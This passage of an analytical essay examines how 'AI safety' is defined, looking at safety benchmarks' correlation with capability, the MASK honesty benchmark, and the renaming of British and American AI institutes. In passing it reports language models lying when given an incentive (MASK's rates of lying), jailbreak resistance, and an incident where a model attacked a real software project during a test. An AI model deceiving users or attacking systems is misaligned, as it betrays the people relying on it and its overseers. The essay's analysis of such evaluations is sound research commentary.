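A commenter on the companion post, nostalgebraist, also pointed out that benchmark scores can correlate highly with capability even if they hardly differ between models. If every model scores between 90% and 91%, nobody will advertise the gain, however closely it follows capability. The co-author adamk agreed that the spread of scores matters and that the paper could have said so explicitly.

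Another commenter, shash42, argued that the correlations may reflect the history of AI development more than the properties of the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have applied more safety techniques. That would produce a positive correlation even if capability did nothing to improve safety. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received unusual amounts of safety training. adamk replied that the correlations are not evidence of a causal connection and may not hold for later models. He suggested calculating them only among models trained in similar ways to reduce the problem.

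This makes the correlation a reasonable warning sign but a poor basis for defining a field. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA was less correlated with scale among weaker models, and they expect sycophancy to change in the same way. By their definition, research on sycophancy could stop being AI safety because newer models were less sycophantic, even if the research itself had not changed. They also say that the ideal is to find training techniques that make safety improve along with capability, and the post *The Sweet Lesson* similarly argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with computing power. A technique that achieved this would be a success for safety research, but it would also move the problem it solved outside their definition.

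The definition is also hard to apply to research that has no benchmark. Ren and colleagues leave out transparency and the detection of trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Nobody could use this method to show that such research is separable from capability, yet the research plainly aims to prevent harm.

### How stable are the correlations?

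Twenty-six models is a small sample. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a measured correlation of 40% would run from about zero to nearly 70%. For a measured correlation of 80%, the lower end would be about 60%. The high figures for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are therefore fairly secure, but those near the 40% line are not. The real uncertainty is greater because the models are related; eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

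In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Their results show how much a small sample can mislead. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each is safe or unsafe. Among the first nine models, the ability to recognise safe records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores, but among 20 models the correlation was 0.16. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark also disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18.

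They found a simpler fault in R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that flags every record as unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its flags are correct because 52.7% of the test's records are unsafe. Its F1 is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. A capabilities correlation would not reveal this problem, because the program has no capability.

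### Separating honesty from accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) followed the recommendation to design a benchmark that doesn't reward capability. They argued that TruthfulQA and similar tests mostly measure whether a model knows the facts, whereas honesty means not contradicting what one believes. MASK therefore tests each model with a neutral question about a fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, and repeats the question to check that the answer is consistent. Another prompt then gives the model a reason to state something false, such as a task where the truth would be inconvenient. A statement that contradicts the model's earlier answer counts as a lie. Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the earlier answer with the facts.

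Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). Among the ten models for which the paper lists rates of lying, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least, in 26.6%.

MASK's design doesn't give models credit for knowledge, but the negative correlation may exaggerate how dishonest larger models are. MASK doesn't count a statement as a lie if the model has no consistent belief, and smaller models more often lack one, so they have fewer opportunities to lie. Similarly, a weak model scores well on WMDP because it knows little.

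### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines construct validity more broadly. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should match less closely with those from benchmarks that measure something else. The researchers collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

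Scores on capability benchmarks mostly correlated with each other, even when one benchmark was supposed to test knowledge and another reasoning. Scores on safety benchmarks often did not, and pairs that shared the label "bias", "refusal" or "safety detection" frequently had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with their own label. This supports the main finding of Ren and colleagues on a larger and newer set of models.

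One example is accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In a typical item, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or simply because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy turned out to correlate more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

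The format of a test also mattered. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Two refusal benchmarks could therefore rank the same models differently because one used multiple choice and the other used free responses.

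Benchmarks can agree weakly even if they are well made. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't rise and fall together. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this within a single benchmark, HarmBench. They analysed how 81 models responded to 398 of its items and concluded that no single tendency to refuse could explain the results. A statistical model that assumed separate abilities for handling direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted the responses much better.

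In the earlier study, whether jailbreak resistance counts as separable from capability may also depend on which requests the benchmark includes. For one kind of attack, Ren and colleagues report an overall correlation with capability of −42.8%, but the correlation was −26.3% for requests about biological and chemical harm and −56.8% for misinformation.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Even a benchmark that measured one property perfectly could miss most of the danger. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using methods from safety engineering. They found that 81% covered only risks the designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. A model can do well on such a list and still fail in a way nobody anticipated.

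They also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Engineers assess a risk by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. A pass rate is also a poor estimate of likelihood, because it doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. After adjusting for how common such requests are in real conversations, they estimated that it would respond unsafely in about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity.

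## How the label affects funding, government policy and company claims

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a broad definition partly because they think definitions affect how much harm people prevent. They argue that people with money or authority choose projects and experts based on whether those count as "AI safety", so changing what the phrase covers changes their choices, and work left outside it loses money and influence.

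The label does not always affect which research gets funded. A funder may judge proposals by their content and ignore the label. A researcher whose topic has gone out of favour may describe it in new words and continue the same work, and another office may fund a project that one has dropped.

It is also hard to tell whether a change of label causes a change in policy or results from one. Carvao (2025), writing about the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute, argues that in governing AI "language is never neutral". But he also says that the way we describe institutions "reflects how we understand their purpose", which would make the name an effect of that understanding, not its cause. If officials decide to care less about long-term risk and then remove "safety" from an institute's name, they are announcing a decision they have already made, and keeping the old name would not have reversed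 it.

### How a field recruits

Private funders and volunteers built much of the field before governments took an interest. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how this happened. They treat the people worried about existential risk from AI as an "epistemic culture", a group with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They analysed four places where that culture forms and spreads: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

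Prize competitions show how a label can steer research. A sponsor pays for the best answers to a question, so people who want the money or the sponsor's attention work on that question. Career advice similarly steers students who have not yet chosen a topic. Ahmed and colleagues argue that members of the community have since spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them continuing influence on the AI debate. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further and credits this culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking.

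This is good evidence that a community with a narrow idea of AI safety recruited people to work on it, but weaker evidence that anyone else lost out as a result. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and did not compare it with others. A donor motivated by extinction risk might otherwise have funded pandemic prevention, which would have left AI ethics no better off. The narrow community may itself have suffered. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that building a separate intellectual world meant giving up some of the strengths of academic research.

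Grant applicants, at least, believe the label matters. Ren and colleagues listed appeals to grantmakers among the sources of safetywashing. But if researchers can win grants by changing how they describe their work, the label affects their descriptions more than their research.

### Britain swaps "safety" for "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) took the exclusion to cover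 the spread of disinformation as well, though the government had named only bias and freedom of speech.

Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the announcement a significant departure from the mandate of November 2023. Both accounts could be true, since the staff may never have done everything in the mandate. Comparing what the staff worked on before and after February 2025 would settle this factual dispute.

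Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department was still dealing with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. This is roughly the arrangement that supporters of separate fields recommend. Whether research on bias lost money depends on the size of those programmes, for which Kyle gave no figures. It probably lost some influence, because he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models, and a test for unfair hiring decisions now has to reach developers some other way.

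The institute dropped bias but kept its research on misaligned models, even though its new name hardly describes that research. Engineers who distinguish security from safety use "security" only for deliberate attacks, which would exclude a model that does damage without being told to. Yet Kyle wrote in the same letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. In October 2026 the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about an Anthropic model that had attacked a real software project during a test.

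AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised a different objection, which did not depend on the British institute's name. The group saw the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of advanced AI, and warned that these systems have security weaknesses of their own.

### The United States removes the word

American officials objected more openly to "safety" itself. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said the way to win at AI was to build things such as "reliable power plants".

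Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reply that safety engineering is part of what makes power plants dependable. They blame AI researchers for the confusion, arguing that once "safety" came to mean alignment and speculation about what future models might do, a politician could dismiss it without seeming to dismiss safety engineering.

This claim that a change of meaning affected politics is unusually direct and only partly convincing. The word's association with speculative dangers probably made it easier to mock. But Fortune reports that Vance used the summit to call for less regulation of AI, and a government with that aim had reason to resist safety rules however safety was defined. Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety, so wanting a reliable plant is different from wanting a safe one.

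In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US AI Safety Institute, changed its agreement with the institute's outside scientists. Biometric Update reports that NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. According to B&T, which cites Wired, NIST had encouraged researchers in earlier agreements to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it asked them to "reduce ideological biases" and no longer mentioned tools for tracking misinformation.

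Here officials did select by label, since they removed the words from a document that sets out what members should contribute. Their stated reason was to rid AI of what the administration called "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". The administration later applied the same idea to federal contracts. Brookings reports that the administration's AI plan told agencies to contract only with developers whose language models are free from "top-down ideological bias", and told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Brookings says this itself sounds like top-down censorship.

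Much of this dispute is about meaning. If a developer adjusts the hiring model from the first section until it rates women and men alike, people who think the old ratings were unfair will say the developer removed a bias, while those who think they were accurate will say the developer added one. Measuring the model's outputs more carefully won't settle that disagreement, but evidence about how well the applicants do the job might help.

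"Safety" had replaced other terms in official language before officials turned against it. A critic in Tech Policy Press recalls that a working group on "Society and Technology" became one on "Safety & Security" without addressing a concern about discrimination. The critic says that over a decade, official language moved from "ethical" to "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe" and finally "secure".

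### New names for the American institute

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He named national security as the pretext, although people sometimes describe the change as a rejection of safety as a pretext for regulation.

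A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a different plan that kept "safety" in the name. An early draft of that announcement gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before. It seems officials could change their minds about using the word without redesigning the agency's role.

NIST (2024) had said the old institute's purpose was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems through tests, evaluations and guidelines. The new center would also evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with developers and look for hidden malicious behaviour. FedScoop judged that the center's main role was roughly the same. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

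Two changes in the center's official list of tasks support Carvao's view that priorities had moved. The center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That makes it harder to justify research on dangers not yet seen in any model, including much of the research on loss of control. The center would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which gives it a reason to play down the dangers that those rules address.

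In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he and his officials thought the old term undersold the technology. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. This renaming came close to a controlled test of a word's effects because only the label changed.

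The renaming had little effect on the work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the twice-renamed institute, lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Giella found that when the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names, so the old term evidently hadn't disqualified them. But the choice of term became a sign of political loyalty. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term.

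Meanwhile the center was weakening for reasons that had little to do with its name. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, and his predecessor lasted only days. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think being close to the president could bring it more money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

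Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, but only one of the two institutes is well funded and still publishing. An institute's budget, leadership and freedom to publish are better guides to what it can do than its name.

In May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium of outside organisations that advises it, from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. Its membership had grown from about 200 to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six working groups, including one on risks and impacts and one on bias and the limitations of generative tools. The American consortium therefore kept bias on its list after the British institute had dropped it, although after the agreement of March 2025 the word may refer to political slant. NIST said it would admit organisations with relevant technical skills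 on a "first-come, first-served basis", which leaves little room for choosing members by how they define safety. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or results, so outsiders cannot easily check what has changed.

### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of the Catastrophic Conception often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

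The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

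In the first and third experiments, reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms were more likely.

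A few headlines seem unlikely to have a strong distraction effect on ordinary readers, though years of alarming coverage might do more. The results also provide little evidence about funders, because a survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to take money from one project to give it to another. A foundation director could read about extinction, remain just as worried about biased hiring, and still move the whole budget to work on extinction risk. Testing this would require grant records from before and after a funder changed its definition of AI safety.

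### What companies mean by a "safety case"

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they give established safety engineering terms new, weaker meanings. This is a version of the charge that companies misstate how safe their products are. They criticize, among other things, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The framework refers to a robustness target "set based on a safety case".

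In engineering, public authorities first decide how much risk people should have to bear, and the developer then writes a safety case to show that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays within that limit. Industrial standards express such limits in numbers. At the strictest of four levels that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, at most once in ten. AI companies instead propose to argue that a model will not, for example, "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they give no probability and do not define a catastrophe.

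The choice of target matters because it determines how many people may die. Khlaaf and Myers West rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and others should decide whether to accept it. A company that sets its own target and then reports meeting it is both measuring the risk and deciding whether to accept it.

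A company could answer that nobody knows the failure rate for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and that a general-purpose model is not used in any single setting. The engineers reply that the company should then assess particular uses. Aviation authorities certify a given aircraft design against requirements for where and how it will fly, and they issue no certificate for vehicles in general. This reply is strong when an army buys a model to help select targets, but weaker for a chatbot that anyone can ask about pathogens, because its developer cannot list all the uses in advance.

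Whether a company may call its argument a "safety case" when there is no stated failure rate to check the model against is partly a question of wording, but the label affects people's decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that military officers who have read safety cases for aircraft may assume that one for a language model offers the same assurance, and approve a system that nobody has tested for the job.

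Other critics accuse companies of exaggerating the danger. Hoes and Gilardi note the common complaint that stories about extinction suit the technology industry, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies use such fears, together with a supposed arms race with China, to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Companies can benefit from these fears because a product that might escape human control sounds powerful, and a government that fears a rival will get it first may buy it before anyone has tested it properly.

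But the same warnings can also seriously hurt companies. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that people could hardly expect to control a system that improved itself without limits. She also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which would stop companies like Wang's from building it. People who call the warnings exaggerated have interests too. Researchers who study present harms gain attention if people see extinction warnings as marketing, and politicians who oppose regulation get an excuse not to act. Wang's job is a reason to check his claim about control, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.
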